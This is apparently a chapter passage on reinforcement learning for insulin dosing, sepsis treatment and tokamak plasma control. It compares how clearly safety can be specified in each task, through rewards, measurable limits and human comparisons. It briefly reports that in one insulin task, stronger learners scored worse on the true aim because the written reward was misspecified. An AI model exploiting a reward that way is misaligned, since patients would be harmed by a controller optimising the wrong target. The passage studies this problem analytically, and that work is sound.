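Insulin dosing has several advantages over driving: a sensor can measure glucose every few minutes, doctors broadly agree on a target range of 3.9 to 10 millimoles per litre, and researchers have a well-established simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2023) applied reinforcement learning from recorded data to simulated patients, who spent 65.3 per cent of the time in the healthy range, compared with 61.6 per cent under the best earlier method they compared. Guangyu Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a different system on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, whose average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre.

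Time in range is still an incomplete specification. It counts half an hour slightly above the range the same as half an hour far below it, although the first does little harm and the second can be fatal. In Pan and colleagues' insulin task, the written reward and the true aim differed over whether to count the patient's health risk or the cost of treatment, and better learners did worse on the true aim. Insulin also keeps working for hours after an injection, so a controller that stops giving it can't undo the doses already given.

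### Sepsis: a late outcome and only records

Treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, lacks most of these advantages. Doctors give fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski et al., 2018) trained a policy on records of about 17,000 intensive-care stays. The policy recommended one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

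The survival reward matches what everyone wants, unlike the CARLA baseline's misspecified reward. But survival is observed long after the treatment decisions, and many other things affect it. Sicker patients also receive more drugs, so high doses are associated with death in the records even where they helped. If the data omit whatever made a doctor think a patient was sicker, the algorithm may learn to give doses that are too low.

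Testing the policy on records is just as hard. A 72-hour record contains 18 decisions. If doctors made the recommended choice half the time, independently at each step, the chance that a patient received the recommended treatment throughout would be 0.5¹⁸, or about one in 260,000. Probably none of 17,000 patients would match. Even with 80 per cent agreement at each step, only about 300 would, and they might differ from the rest in other ways. Gottesman and colleagues warned about such small effective samples in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019).

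More recently, Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, took on a narrower problem and learned only when to start one drug. Their rule would have given it to 87 per cent of patients, while doctors had given it to 31 per cent. The odds of dying in hospital were about a fifth lower when treatment followed the rule. Because treatment has to match the rule on only one decision, many more patient records are useful for evaluating it. The result is still a correlation, however, and only a randomised trial could establish that the rule saves lives.

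Using doctors' preferences between two treatment plans would not solve this problem, because doctors would judge the plans by current practice. Reinforcement learning is used here because nobody knows whether current practice is best.

### Fusion: targets and limits that instruments can measure

A tokamak is a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, for research into fusion power. Degrave and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a network in a simulator and then ran it on a real tokamak in Switzerland. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, too fast for a person to judge each action.

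Physicists could still specify their goals numerically. The reward measured how close the plasma came to a target current, position and shape. Training runs ended if the plasma or the coils went beyond set operating limits. The designers also penalised the policy for entering conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable, so it learned to avoid them. The policy produced several plasma shapes on the real machine, including two separate plasmas held at once.

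Some dangers in a tokamak are harder to measure. In a tearing instability, the magnetic field lines break and rejoin, and the plasma may escape. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo and colleagues (2024) trained a network on past experiments to predict the risk of this instability. Their controller earned reward for higher plasma pressure while the predicted risk stayed below a threshold. Above the threshold, it lost reward in proportion to the excess. On a tokamak in San Diego, the controller kept the plasma stable while pursuing high pressure.

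Controlling a fusion plasma is close to a driver's problem, since more pressure is useful but brings more risk. It is easier in that past experiments contain many instabilities to learn from, and a failed run on an experimental machine usually wastes only time. On a large power plant, a sudden loss of the plasma could damage the walls, so engineers could not collect failures as freely.

### What makes safety easy to specify

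The table sets these tasks beside driving and chat. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Task | When harm shows | Agreed limits | Simulator good enough to train in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma shape | milliseconds | yes | yes, in known conditions |
| Insulin dosing | minutes to hours | mostly | for glucose, largely |
| Chat answer | often on reading | disputed | not needed |
| Driving | seconds, but very rarely | for some rules | in part |
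| Sepsis treatment | days to weeks | few | no |

Speed of action matters far less than whether an instrument can detect actual or approaching harm soon enough to link it to the action that caused it. In the table, specifications range from clearest for the fastest task to least usable for the slowest. Where harm can be detected that early, engineers can write a reward or a limit, and preferences add little. Agreement on the limit also helps, although the insulin example shows that people can agree on a range and still misjudge the relative harm of going above or below it.

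Human comparisons are most useful where no instrument detects the harm but a person can see it in what they are comparing. Many chat answers meet this condition, as does a car's failure to yield. Sepsis dosing does not, because someone comparing two treatment plans on paper can't tell which patient will live.

Driving is hard partly because it combines these cases. A program can check some rules and a person can judge others, but neither can tell from one clip whether 40 km/h is too fast past a row of parked vans, because that harm is visible only in the crash rate.
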